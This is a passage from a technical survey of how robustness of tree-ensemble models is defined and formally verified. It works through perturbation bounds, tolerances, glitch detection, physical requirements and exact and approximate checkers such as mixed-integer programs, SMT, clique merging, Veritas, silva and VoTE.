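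Even after scaling, the ball extends equally far in both directions along each feature. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) criticizes p-norms for assuming that all features are equally hard for an attacker to change and that raising a feature is as hard as lowering it. For example, the author of a malicious file can easily add harmless content but can't remove the code that does the damage. The paper proposes using domain knowledge to set the bounds for each feature.

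Vos and Verwer's definition allows this. Each feature j has one bound l_j for decreases and another r_j for increases, and the perturbed input must satisfy

x_j − l_j ≤ x′_j ≤ x_j + r_j for every j.

The allowed region is still a box, so one can find the cells it touches by comparing intervals. Setting both of a feature's bounds to 0 freezes it, which suits facts that can't change, such as an applicant's date of birth. If a can fall by up to 0.2 or rise by up to 1 from (5, 5) and b is frozen, the reachable scores are 17 and 21. The worst-case change is 4 and the label stays negative, whereas the ball of radius 1 gave a change of 6 and a positive label.

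### Whole numbers and categories

When Einziger and colleagues encode the problem for a solver, they let a real feature take any value within ε of the original, but they restrict a whole-number feature to the whole numbers in that interval. Suppose one tree tests for at most 2.5 bedrooms and another for at most 2.7. Without the restriction, the solver could return a counterexample with 2.6 bedrooms, which lies in a cell between the two thresholds that no real house can reach.

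Scaling can also unintentionally prevent a whole-number feature from changing. A count from 0 to 4 has steps of 0.25 after scaling to the range from 0 to 1, so it can't change at all when ε = 0.1. This may be intended, but it is better to make that choice explicit with a per-feature bound.

Categories have no natural distance. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, number them, and point out that this puts categories on a line when they should all be equally far apart. If cash, card and transfer become 0, 1 and 2, a bound of 1 allows a switch from cash to card but not from cash to transfer. The other common encoding gives each category its own feature, with the value 1 if the category applies and 0 if it doesn't. Any bound below 1 then rules out every switch, while a bound of 1 allows switches but also impossible combinations, such as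 a payment in both cash and card. The most direct solution is to list the permitted substitutions and check each one while the numerical features vary within a ball.

### Finding a value for ε

If noise is the concern, the sensor's stated accuracy is the natural starting point for choosing ε. How likely each error is within that bound matters only for the probabilistic version of robustness. Benchmark datasets rarely state the sensor's accuracy, and Gerlach and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, researchers had chosen ε arbitrarily for each dataset.

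They instead train an ordinary random forest and look for the ε at which an attacker could make about 10 per cent of its correct predictions wrong. For example, if the forest is right on 90 per cent of the test inputs, it should stay right throughout the ball on about 81 per cent of the test inputs. The search starts from a guess, checks the test inputs, adjusts ε and repeats. They chose a low percentage because larger perturbations are easier for an attack detector to spot.

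On the larger or more complex datasets, this ε tended to be smaller for forests with deeper trees, while the number of trees made little difference. One could therefore search with a forest with a tenth of the trees, which was 10 to over 1,000 times faster.

An ε found this way is useful for comparing training methods because it makes the test neither too easy nor too hard. It is a poor basis for a safety claim because a more fragile forest produces a smaller ε, but the real noise is no smaller.

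Vos and Verwer work out how large ε can be before the data make good results impossible. Suppose the data have a single feature, with a negative training point at 0.30 and a positive one at 0.36. With ε = 0.04, both can move to 0.33. Any model gives 0.33 a single label, which is wrong for one of the two points, so no model can be correct and robust at both. For a whole dataset, they pair oppositely labelled points whose perturbation ranges overlap, using each point at most once and forming as many pairs as possible. Any model fails on at least one point in each pair, so with 100 points and 20 pairs, no model can be correct and robust at more than 80 points.

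As ε grows, more ranges overlap and this limit falls. Eventually the best available model gives every input the most common label, so comparing training methods at that ε is pointless.

### Rotations and changes in lighting

Some ordinary changes to an input fall outside any ball small enough to be useful. If a handwritten digit shifts by one pixel, the pixels along its edges can go from black to white. A largest-coordinate ball that includes this shift lets every pixel change by that much, so it contains every possible image.

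In *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2023) instead give each pixel its own interval. They combine a change in lighting with a rotation, a shift or a change of scale. For rotations, they turn the image in small steps, record the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes, and widen that interval to allow for darkening and brightening. In their worked example, a pixel with value 5 takes the values 6, 2, 3, 1 and 4 as the image turns. Its interval is 1 to 6, which becomes 0 to 7 when the lighting can change by 1 in either direction.

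The result is a box with different bounds for each pixel, so existing checkers for tree ensembles can use it. The value of a pixel in a blank corner barely changes, while the value of one at the edge of a stroke can change a lot. But the box also contains images that no rotation produces, because one pixel can take its value from a turn of 2 degrees and its neighbour from a turn of 9, and a counterexample may be one of these images. A proof of robustness covers every angle that was tried, and the gaps between those angles are small. For images of digits, the range from 0 to 10 degrees had 1,001 steps.

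Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested forests and boosted models on rotated digits and rescaled letters, allowing each pixel to darken by up to 2 levels or brighten by up to 3 on the 256-level scale. They doubled the training data by adding randomly rotated or rescaled copies, but the models were still robust at far fewer images than they classified correctly. Adding trees raised accuracy but lowered robustness. Some of the shortfall in robustness may come from the impossible images in the box, so these results probably overstate how often a real rotation would cause a misclassification.

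A person still has to choose the range of angles, because a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, and the model should then change its answer. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani recommend involving a domain expert and checking small ranges.

### Absolute and relative tolerances

Einziger and colleagues define δ as an absolute amount, such as the $100,000 they allow for house prices when the area changes by up to 160 square feet. The same amount can be generous for one input and strict for another. A change of $20,000 is 10 per cent of a $200,000 house but only 1 per cent of a $2 million house. A relative tolerance r scales with the original output:

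|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ r · |f(x)|.

When the tolerance is a fraction r of the score at the starting point, the order of the two inputs matters. With r = 0.2, the score of 17 at (5, 5) gives a tolerance of 3.4, so moving to (5.7, 5), where the score is 21, is a violation because the score changes by 4. The reverse move is acceptable because the tolerance at (5.7, 5) is 4.2.

A relative tolerance also shrinks to 0 as the output approaches 0. This may be too strict for a rainfall forecast on a dry day, where a small absolute minimum for the tolerance would help. For prices, another option is to train the model on the logarithm of the price and apply an absolute tolerance to the logarithm. With δ = 0.1 on the natural logarithm, the predicted price can fall by at most 9.5 per cent or rise by at most 10.5 per cent, and the order of the two inputs no longer matters.

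### Log-odds and probabilities

In a boosted classifier with two classes, the score s is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the positive class. The sigmoid function turns it back into p. A tolerance can apply to either number, but the two scales treat confident predictions very differently. A step of 1 in log-odds has these effects:

| Log-odds | Probability | Change in probability |
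|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.500 to 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.881 to 0.953 | 0.072 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.982 to 0.993 | 0.011 |

The sigmoid's slope explains the pattern. At probability p the slope is

p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²,

which is never more than 1/4. A change of at most δ in log-odds therefore changes the probability by at most δ/4. To keep the probability within 0.05, for example, it is enough to keep the log-odds within 0.2. For δ of 4 or more the bound is useless because no probability can change by more than 1.

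A bound on the change in probability does not bound the change in log-odds. If the predicted chance of a machine failure rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the probability changes by only 0.009 but the log-odds change by 2.3. Someone who multiplies the probability by the cost of a failure may reasonably ignore this change, and should set δ on the probability. Someone who watches for early signs of a rare failure would not ignore a tenfold increase in risk, so they should set δ on the log-odds.

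At a known input, one can convert a probability tolerance exactly instead of using δ/4. Suppose p = 0.9 and the tolerance is 0.05. The score is then 2.20 and may range from 1.73 to 2.94, which correspond to probabilities of 0.85 and 0.95. A checker can apply these limits directly to the sum of the trees. The score may fall by 0.46 or rise by 0.75, so a single δ would be too strict in one direction or too loose in the other.

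### When the output ought to change

A real cut-off, such as a university's minimum grade, may run through the ball around an input, however carefully one chooses ε and δ. A smaller ε leaves fewer inputs close enough to the cut-off to be affected, but it can't eliminate them.

The study by Chandra and colleagues gives an idea of how common this is. The 258 label changes described earlier came from the first model in this table, which was trained on a benchmark dataset called ijcnn1:

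| Model | ε | Expected | Unexpected | Inconclusive | Glitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1, robust training | 0.004 | 35 | 137 | 86 | 34 |
| ijcnn1, ordinary training | 0.004 | 133 | 217 | 46 | 31 |
| Breast cancer, robust training | 0.278 | 190 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Web spam, robust training | 0.004 | 0 | 333 | 128 | 0 |
| Web spam, ordinary training | 0.004 | 10 | 96 | 19 | 72 |

A violation counts as expected if the training points within ε of the test input include both labels. This classification depends heavily on ε. The breast cancer model has by far the largest ε in the table, so its neighbourhoods are more likely to contain both labels, and 95 per cent of its violations count as expected. An unexpected violation does not necessarily mean the model is wrong, because a real cut-off can pass through a neighbourhood where all the training points lie on one side.

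### Outputs that jump and return

Chandra and colleagues propose looking for a narrower kind of fault, the "glitches" in the last column. A glitch occurs when the output drops and then recovers, or rises and then falls back, as one feature increases slightly. For example, it would be odd for a university to reject grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept 8.65, and no single cut-off could explain those decisions.

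Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in one feature, with x in the middle. Its output must be lower than both of the others, or higher than both. The magnitude of the glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance from x⁻ to x⁺:

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / d(x⁻, x⁺).

The three-tree example contains a dip in the score. With b = 5, the score is 20 at a = 4.5, falls to 17 at a = 5 and rises to 21 just above a = 5.6. Dividing the smaller jump, 3, by the distance between the outer points, just over 1.1, gives a magnitude of about 2.7. The label stays negative throughout, so checking only labels would miss the dip.

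A breast cancer model that Chandra and colleagues trained has a more worrying glitch. As the average number of concave points in the cell outlines rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, the predicted likelihood of malignancy falls from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rises to 0.71. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. However, the input they looked at has a standard error of −0.6 for the cell radius, and a standard error can't be negative. No patient could have these measurements, so the search needed bounds on each feature's value.

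Searching for glitches instead of robustness violations gives far fewer results to review, 34 instead of 258 for the ijcnn1 model, but it misses some serious faults. A tiny change that raises a predicted risk from 0.1 to 0.9 is not a glitch if the risk stays there. The definition also covers changes to only one feature at a time, while noise usually affects several. Because the magnitude is a ratio, a jump of 0.001 up and back within a distance of 0.0001 scores 10, more than the glitch in the three-tree example. Reports should therefore give the size of the jump alongside the magnitude.

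Finding glitches isn't easier than checking robustness in general, either. Chandra and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4.

### Physical requirements in place of a ball

When experts know how the output should depend on the inputs, they can state that directly. Kumar does this for lateral spreading, using 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. He sets four requirements:

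- **A.** The model must not predict spreading where groundwater is more than 5 metres deep.
- **B.** Stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk if nothing else changes.
- **C.** The model must not predict spreading more than 2.5 kilometres from a free face when shaking is below 0.35 g.
- **D.** The same applies as in C, but only on ground with a slope below 0.1 per cent.

None of these requirements involves a reference input or an ε. Three of them fix the label throughout a region, and B compares pairs of inputs that can be far apart. Kumar encodes the model and the negation of each requirement as a logical formula, then uses a solver to search for an input that satisfies both. The solver either finds a violation or proves that none exists within the stated range of inputs.

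He tested boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, which add up functions of one or two features. Some versions had monotone constraints, which force the output to move in only one direction as a feature increases.

| Model | Test accuracy | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 82.5% | none |
| Boosted trees, monotone in three features | 69.3% | B |
| Explainable boosting machine | 80.1% | none |
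| Explainable boosting machine, monotone in shaking | 70.5% | B |
| Explainable boosting machine, monotone in all four features | 67.2% | B, C, D |

The last model narrowly fails A, with a probability of 50.3 per cent at a groundwater depth of 5.003 metres. Monotone constraints can't guarantee A, because they control the direction the output moves but not the level it reaches.

Sampling would have missed some of these failures. Kumar tested the unconstrained boosted trees on a grid of 1.6 billion points and found no violation of C, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lie between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from a free face, on almost flat ground. Such a narrow range may matter little in practice, because the 2.5-kilometre limit is itself a judgement for this site. The failure of B is more serious, because increasing the shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 g lowered the predicted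 risk, contrary to basic soil mechanics.

Of the 33 variants Kumar trained, none was more than 80 per cent accurate while meeting all four requirements. But meeting the requirements proves little by itself, because a model that never predicts spreading meets all four and is right at about 58 per cent of the sites, the share that did not spread. Kumar describes the requirements as necessary but not sufficient, and says engineers elsewhere would have to recalibrate the thresholds.

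Physical requirements can't replace a limit on sensitivity either. If a model satisfies B, its predicted risk never falls as shaking rises, but it can still jump from low to high when the shaking reading changes by 0.001 g. Only a check with a suitable ε and δ would reveal that jump.

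## Checking the definition for one input

Given an input x, a bound ε and a tolerance δ, a checker has to decide whether any point in the ball around x changes the score by more than δ. The ball contains infinitely many points but meets only finitely many cells, so a computer can always find the answer if it has enough time. A checker is sound if it never certifies an input that isn't robust, and complete if it certifies every input that is. Exact methods are both sound and complete, but faster methods are often incomplete, so they miss some robust inputs.

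### One tree

A single tree is easy to check. The check starts at the root with the interval from x_j − ε to x_j + ε for each feature j. At each test, it follows every branch that the intervals allow and cuts the tested feature's interval at the threshold. It ends at exactly the leaves whose boxes meet the ball, and their highest and lowest values give the worst-case change. For Tree 2 of the three-tree example at (5, 5) with ε = 1, feature a runs from 4 to 6, so the check reaches both leaves. The output can rise from 5 to 8, so the worst-case change is 3.

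The walk visits each node at most once, so the work grows linearly with the size of the tree. Chen and colleagues give a version for classifiers that needs no ε and finds the minimal perturbation directly, by tracking the largest change that any feature has needed so far. In the three-leaf tree that has the same labels as the whole three-tree example, reaching the positive leaf from (5, 5) requires a to rise by just over 0.6 at the first test and b by just over 0.8 at the second. The positive leaf is therefore 0.8 away, which is also the right answer for the ensemble.

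One could in principle turn any ensemble into a single tree and check that tree, but an ensemble of practical size usually has too many cells for this to be feasible.

### Why adding up the trees is not enough

The obvious shortcut for an ensemble is to check each tree separately and add up the results. At (5, 5) with ε = 1, this gives:

| Tree | Leaves within reach | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
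| 1 | 10 if a ≤ 5.6, 14 if a > 5.6 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 if a ≤ 4.5, 5 if a > 4.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 if b ≤ 5.8, 4 if b > 5.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 17 | 26 |

The score at (5, 5) is 17, and within the ball it can't fall and can rise by at most 9. This bound proves robustness for any tolerance of 9 or more. The true maximum in the ball is 23, a rise of only 6, because Tree 1 outputs 14 only if a > 5.6 and Tree 2 outputs 8 only if a ≤ 4.5, so no input gets both. The ensemble is therefore robust at (5, 5) with a tolerance of 7, but the bound of 9 is too loose to prove it.

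The label has the same problem. It is positive only if the score exceeds 22. The simple bound certifies the negative label up to ε = 0.6, where the highest total is 10 + 8 + 2 = 20. Just above 0.6, the leaf with value 14 becomes reachable and the bound rises to 24, so it no longer certifies the label, even though the label is safe up to ε = 0.8.

The widely spaced thresholds in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* rule out such conflicts between trees, but in ordinary ensembles the checker has to determine which leaves can occur together.

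### How hard the problem is

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that deciding whether a tree ensemble has a positive score for at least one input is NP-complete. They do this by translating 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into this question. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x₀ is true, or x₁ is false, or x₂ is true", and the task is to find values for the variables that make every clause true.

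Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true if it exceeds 0.5. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables. Only one combination of test results makes the clause false, and the leaf for that combination has the value −m, where m is the number of clauses. Every other leaf has the value 1. If all the clauses are true, the score is m. If at least one is false, the score is at most

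−m + (m − 1) = −1.

The score is therefore positive somewhere exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

Making ε small doesn't make the check easier in the worst case. At the input where every feature is exactly 0.5, every variable is false. Any increase in a feature, however small, makes its variable true, so every combination of true and false lies within any positive ε of this input. Using shallow trees doesn't make the check much easier either, because these trees have only three levels.

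The result means no known method is fast for every ensemble. It implies much less about the ensembles people train, which Kantchelian and colleagues note may be easy to check in practice. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the model on it once, but no known method gives a short proof of robustness for every robust ensemble.

Chen and colleagues give a more precise limit. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the time for an exact check grows no faster than the smaller of

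n^K and (2Kn)^d.

An exact check is therefore feasible if there are very few trees or very few features. With 100 trees of 32 leaves and two features, the second expression is 6,400², or about 41 million, which a computer can handle easily. With 28 features, it exceeds 10¹⁰⁶, and the first expression is even larger. For such models, theory gives no useful estimate of how long a check takes, so the only way to find out is to run it.

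### Mixed-integer programs

The exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues finds the minimal perturbation by solving a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimizes a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for these programs have existed for decades.

Each distinct test in the ensemble becomes a variable that is 1 if the input passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. In the three-tree example, let p₁ stand for a ≤ 4.5, p₂ for a ≤ 5.6 and p₃ for b ≤ 5.8. The score is then

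23 + 3p₁ − 4p₂ − 2p₃.

Any input with a ≤ 4.5 also has a ≤ 5.6, so the program includes the constraint p₁ ≤ p₂. This constraint closes the gap between 9 and 6. Without it, the solver could set p₁ = 1 and p₂ = p₃ = 0, which gives a score of 26, which no input can reach. The constraint lowers the maximum to 23.

Deeper trees also need a variable for each leaf. The leaf variables of a tree must add up to 1, and a leaf's variable can be 1 only if every test on the path to that leaf has the result the path requires. The program still grows only linearly with the size of the ensemble.

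To measure the perturbation, let B be the largest change in any feature. From (5, 5), feature a must change by 0.5 if p₁ = 1 and by 0.6 if p₂ = 0, while feature b must change by 0.8 if p₃ = 0. The full program for the label is to minimize B subject to

0.5p₁ + 0.6(1 − p₂) ≤ B,
0.8(1 − p₃) ≤ B,
p₁ ≤ p₂,
23 + 3p₁ − 4p₂ − 2p₃ > 22.

Only p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = 0 satisfies the last line, so the minimal perturbation is 0.8. For a regressor, the last line instead requires a score above 17 + δ, and a second program requires a score below 17 − δ.

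Solvers have limited numerical precision and can't handle strict inequalities directly. When a feature has to cross a threshold, Kantchelian and colleagues therefore place it 0.0001 past the threshold, a margin about the size of the solver's rounding errors. A result that depends on a smaller margin isn't reliable.

The solver starts by letting the variables take fractional values between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy. It then fixes variables at 0 or 1 one after another, and abandons any branch that can't improve on the best solution so far. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially.

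The first step alone gives a valid lower bound on the minimal perturbation, because allowing fractions cannot raise the minimum, but the bound is often poor. In the example it is about 0.55, worse than the 0.6 from adding up the trees. The solver reaches this value by setting p₂ to 0.09 and p₃ to 0.32, as if an input could partly pass a test.

Chen and colleagues timed the exact program on boosted models. It took an average of 0.012 seconds per input for a model with 4 trees and 68 minutes for one with 300 trees of depth 8. But the number of trees is a poor predictor of running time. The program took only 23 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a model with 1,000 trees of depth 6 for the same task to withstand attacks, and the solver was still running after a day.

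### Logical formulas

VeriGB, a tool by Einziger and colleagues, is also exact, but it turns the question into a logical formula. An SMT solver then either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none.

Each leaf becomes a statement that the input passes the right tests and the tree has that leaf's value. A tree joins its leaves with "or". If w₁ is the output of Tree 1, the formula for that tree is

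(a ≤ 5.6 and w₁ = 10) or (a > 5.6 and w₁ = 14).

The formula for the ensemble joins the trees' formulas with "and" and sets the score to w₁ + w₂ + w₃. VeriGB then adds two conditions: the input lies in the ball, and the score changes by more than the tolerance. At (5, 5) with ε = 1 and a tolerance of 7, a violation needs a score above 24. That is possible only if Tree 1 outputs 14 and Tree 2 outputs 8, which requires both a > 5.6 and a ≤ 4.5. No value of a satisfies both, so the formula has no solution and the ensemble is robust at (5, 5) for this tolerance. With a tolerance of 5, the solver would return a counterexample such as (5.7, 5.9).

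Before calling the solver, VeriGB removes every leaf that no input within ε can reach. At ε = 0.7, for instance, b can't exceed 5.8, so Tree 3 always outputs 2 and VeriGB removes its other leaf. This only requires comparing intervals, and it helps most when ε is small.

For a classifier with several classes, VeriGB checks separately whether each other class can outscore the original label. The checks run in parallel, and they all stop once one finds a counterexample. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, there are 42 checks per image.

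VeriGB's formula treats a change of exactly δ as a violation, so it can produce false counterexamples. At (5, 5) with ε = 1 and δ = 6, the point (5.7, 5.9) would count as a counterexample because the score rises by exactly 6, although the ensemble is robust by the definition.

VeriGB's solver becomes slow on large models. With 100 trees of depth 10, it exceeded a ten-minute limit on about 60 per cent of the digit images. Kumar uses a similar approach, but writes each tree as nested "if" statements instead of a list of leaves. His model has 100 trees of depth 5, with 2,380 leaves. He also rounds the thresholds and leaf values to the precision of XGBoost, the library that trained the model. Without this rounding, the solver and the running model might place the same input on different sides of a threshold.

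### Merging trees in groups

Chen and colleagues give a faster method that starts from the simple bound of 9 and tightens it step by step. They draw a graph with a point for each leaf within reach and join two leaves if their boxes overlap. At (5, 5) with ε = 1, the graph has six points. Lines join all pairs of leaves from different trees, except that Tree 1's leaf with value 14 is not joined to Tree 2's leaf with value 8.

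A set of points that are all joined to each other is a clique. Each clique with one leaf from every tree corresponds to a cell that meets the ball, and the example has six such cliques. Comparing leaves in pairs is enough because boxes that all overlap each other in pairs share a point. For intervals on a line, every other interval overlaps the one that starts furthest to the right and starts no later than it does, so they all contain the points just after its start. For boxes, the same argument applies to each feature in turn. The ball is also a box, so the shared point can lie inside it.

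Listing every clique gives the exact answer but can take exponential time. The faster method merges a few trees at a time, lists the compatible combinations within each group, and adds up the highest value from each group. If Trees 1 and 2 form a group, their compatible combinations total 18, 15 and 19. Adding the highest, 19, to 4 from Tree 3 gives 23, which is the exact answer.

How much merging tightens the bound depends on which trees are grouped. If Trees 2 and 3 merge first, their highest total is 8 + 4 = 12, since those leaves are compatible. Adding 14 from Tree 1 gives 26 again, so this merge does not tighten the bound. Merging the groups can tighten it, and the bound is exact once all the trees are in one group. A user can stop at any level and still have a valid bound.

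Chen and colleagues compared this method with the exact program, the version that allows fractions, and an attack that searches for counterexamples. The table gives the average perturbation size that each method found on ordinary boosted models, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Model | Fractions allowed | Cliques | Exact | Attack | Exact time | Clique time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
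| Breast cancer | 0.064 | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| ijcnn1 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 4.6 s | 0.1 s |
| Web spam | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 | 47 s | 0.4 s |
| Forest cover | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 355 s | 3.4 s |
| Digits | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.070 | 367 s | 5.1 s |
| Higgs boson | 0.00035 | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.015 | 68 min | 1.3 s |

The first two columns give lower bounds on the minimal perturbation, and the attack gives an upper bound. The clique bound was between 66 and 100 per cent of the exact value. On the Higgs boson model, it took about a second to compute, while the exact program took more than an hour. The exact program was so slow on the last three models that its averages cover only 50 inputs instead of 500, which makes those comparisons less precise.

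Chen and colleagues also checked whether leaves in neighbouring trees or groups are compatible before adding up their values. This raised the Higgs boson bound only from 0.0022 to 0.0023 and increased the running time from 1.3 to 22 seconds.

### Searching for the highest score

Merging trees does not account for which conflicts affect the bound, as the example with Trees 2 and 3 shows. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) instead searches for the highest score directly. Its tool, Veritas, chooses one leaf per tree, in order. For each partial choice, it computes an optimistic total by adding the values of the chosen leaves and the highest value among the compatible leaves of each remaining tree. It always extends whichever partial choice has the highest optimistic total.

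At (5, 5) with ε = 1, the search goes as follows:

1. Before any choice, the optimistic total is 14 + 8 + 4 = 26.
2. Choosing 10 in Tree 1 gives 10 + 8 + 4 = 22. Choosing 14 rules out the 8 in Tree 2, so it gives 14 + 5 + 4 = 23.
3. Veritas extends the choice of 14 with 5 and then 4, which completes it with a score of 23.

The only alternative can reach at most 22, so 23 is the maximum. If the tolerance is 7, any score up to 24 is acceptable, and the search can stop after the second step. A second search finds the lowest score, to check whether the score can fall by more than the tolerance.

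If time runs out, the highest optimistic total is still a valid upper bound on the maximum. Veritas can give less weight to its estimates for the remaining trees so that it completes some choices sooner. Each complete choice corresponds to a real input, and the ensemble's output for that input is a lower bound. The result is a range for the maximum and an input that reaches the lower end.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the clique method on a digit classifier with 50 trees of depth 5, allowing 10 seconds for each bound. Veritas gave a tighter bound every time, and in 59 per cent of cases it matched the clique method's best bound more than 1,000 times faster. It improved the certified radius in only 15.5 per cent of searches. But in 99 per cent of cases it also found a counterexample just outside its radius, which proved that the radius was the best possible.

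### Splitting the ball

Two other exact tools, silva and VoTE, divide the ball into smaller boxes until they can decide each one. Both use abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on a simple description (here, a box) of many inputs at once.

Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, describe silva, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe VoTE. The basic procedure is the same:

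1. Find the leaves of each tree that the box meets, and add up the lowest and highest values to get a range of scores.
2. If every score in the range is acceptable, the box passes. If none is, every input in the box is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, cut the box along the leaf boxes of the next tree and repeat the procedure on each piece.

Once every tree has had its turn, each piece lies in a single cell, so step 2 always gives an answer.

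At (5, 5) with ε = 1 and a tolerance of 7, scores from 10 to 24 are acceptable. The simple bound over the whole ball is 17 to 26, which is inconclusive. Cutting along Tree 1 gives a range of 17 to 22 for a ≤ 5.6 and 21 to 23 for a > 5.6. Both ranges are acceptable, so this one cut proves robustness. If the tolerance is 5, the piece with a > 5.6 needs another cut at b = 5.8. Every input in the part above that cut has a score of 23 and is therefore a counterexample.

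The order of the trees affects the speed here too. If the first cut were along Tree 3, the piece with b > 5.8 would have a range of 19 to 26 and need further cuts. VoTE takes the trees in the order they appear in the model file, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest studying better orders.

The tools search in different orders. When silva checks a classifier, it starts with the boxes that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, and if it finds a counterexample, it returns a whole box of them. VoTE finishes one branch before it starts another, so its memory use grows only linearly with the number of trees. It also keeps the test for acceptable outputs separate from the search, so it can check requirements other than robustness. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used it to check ten requirements for an aircraft collision avoidance system, such as which advice the system may give when two aircraft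 are far apart vertically.

Ranzato and Zanella reported that silva was faster than VoTE, by a factor of 6.6 on one boosted model. But they had trained separate models for the two tools. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani later ran both tools on the same models, using the MNIST test set of handwritten digits, a perturbation of one brightness level per pixel and a limit of 60 seconds per image:

| Model | silva time | VoTE time | silva memory | VoTE memory | Unsolved by silva | Unsolved by VoTE |
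|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 trees of depth 10 | 51 s | 21 s | 4.5 GB | 0.10 GB | 0 | 0 |
| Forest, 75 trees of depth 5 | 9,710 s | 7,860 s | 51 GB | 0.07 GB | 91 | 84 |
| Boosted, 100 trees of depth 10 | 136 s | 83 s | 9.6 GB | 0.16 GB | 0 | 0 |
| Boosted, 150 trees of depth 10 | 7,745 s | 6,795 s | 35 GB | 0.23 GB | 73 | 68 |

The times are for the whole test set on one processor core. Although Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani were testing their own tool, their comparison is the fairer of the two because the models and time limits were the same. The difference in speed is modest, but the difference in memory is large enough to determine what one can run. Low memory use also makes checking many images at once practical, and with 32 cores VoTE checked the forest of 75 trees in 296 seconds instead of 7,860. Where both tools solved the same number of images, they found the same number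 to be robust, which is some evidence that both work correctly.

### Attacks

An attack looks for a counterexample by trying perturbations that seem promising. It can disprove robustness but never prove it.

An attack that misses the nearest counterexample can make a model look much more robust than it is. In tests by Chen and colleagues on a web spam model, an attack that used only the model's predicted labels found an average perturbation of 0.027, while the exact minimum was 0.00076, about 36 times smaller. An attack that can read the trees has more information to use.

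Kantchelian and colleagues designed an attack of this second kind that tries to change as few features as possible. At each step it changes the one feature that moves the score furthest towards the other label. From (5, 5), lowering a to 4.5 raises the score by 3, raising a above 5.6 raises it by 4, and raising b above 5.8 raises it by 2. The attack therefore raises a first, which brings the score to 21, and then b, which brings it to 23 and makes the label positive.

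The attack walks through each tree once and abandons any path that requires a second feature to change. At each leaf it reaches, it records which feature has to change, to what range of values, and how much the tree's output changes. Adding up these records across the trees gives the best single-feature change. This avoids running the whole model for every possible change, which would be slow. The work is roughly proportional to the size of the model, apart from a logarithmic factor.

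Choosing the best single change each time can still miss a counterexample. Suppose the model is the small tree that outputs a positive label only if a > 5.6 and b > 5.8. From (5, 5), changing either feature alone doesn't affect the output, so no single change ranks above another.

An attack that moves in small steps can get stuck before reaching a higher score. In the three-tree example, one such attack starts at (4, 5), where the score is 20, and accepts only steps that don't lower the score. It can reach 22 by raising b above 5.8. To reach 23, it would then have to raise a above 5.6, but the score falls to 19 on the way, so the attack stays at 22.

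Attacks can also help exact methods. For the model their solver couldn't finish in a day, Kantchelian and colleagues gave the solver a counterexample from their fast attack as a starting point. It could then ignore any branch that couldn't lead to a smaller perturbation. They stopped the solver after an hour and kept the best counterexample, whose perturbation size is an upper bound on the minimum.

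### Current limits on size

Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses these approaches. Gerlach and colleagues checked their models' test inputs with mixed-integer programs, which took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. In one of their experiments, the time grew exponentially with model size. Kumar's model has 100 trees but only four features, which limits the number of possible leaf combinations. Zhao and colleagues use boxes for the harder task of measuring how much of the input space violates a requirement, rather than only whether any of it does.

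It is hard to say which tool is strongest, because the comparisons come from people testing their own tools, on different models and with different time limits. Devos and colleagues also didn't compare Veritas with silva or VoTE, because those tools only check whether an input is robust for a given ε and don't search for the smallest perturbation.

For boosted models that classify digits, exact checks with VoTE are practical up to around 100 to 150 trees of depth 10 if each pixel can change by only one brightness level. Larger perturbations allow an input to reach more leaves, so the practical limit on the number of trees can be much lower. Ranzato and Zanella tested silva on a boosted model with only 25 trees of depth 7. Each input consisted of 48 measurements of electric current, and each measurement could change by 1 per cent of its range. The check took less than 30 seconds for more than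 99 per cent of the inputs, but about 23 minutes for the slowest.

The type of ensemble doesn't determine how long the check takes either. In the tests by Gerlach and colleagues, forests took about ten times as long to check as boosted models. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) also reports much shorter times for boosted models than for forests with the same number and depth of trees. But on the electric current data, Ranzato and Zanella found forests faster to check, even with deeper trees.

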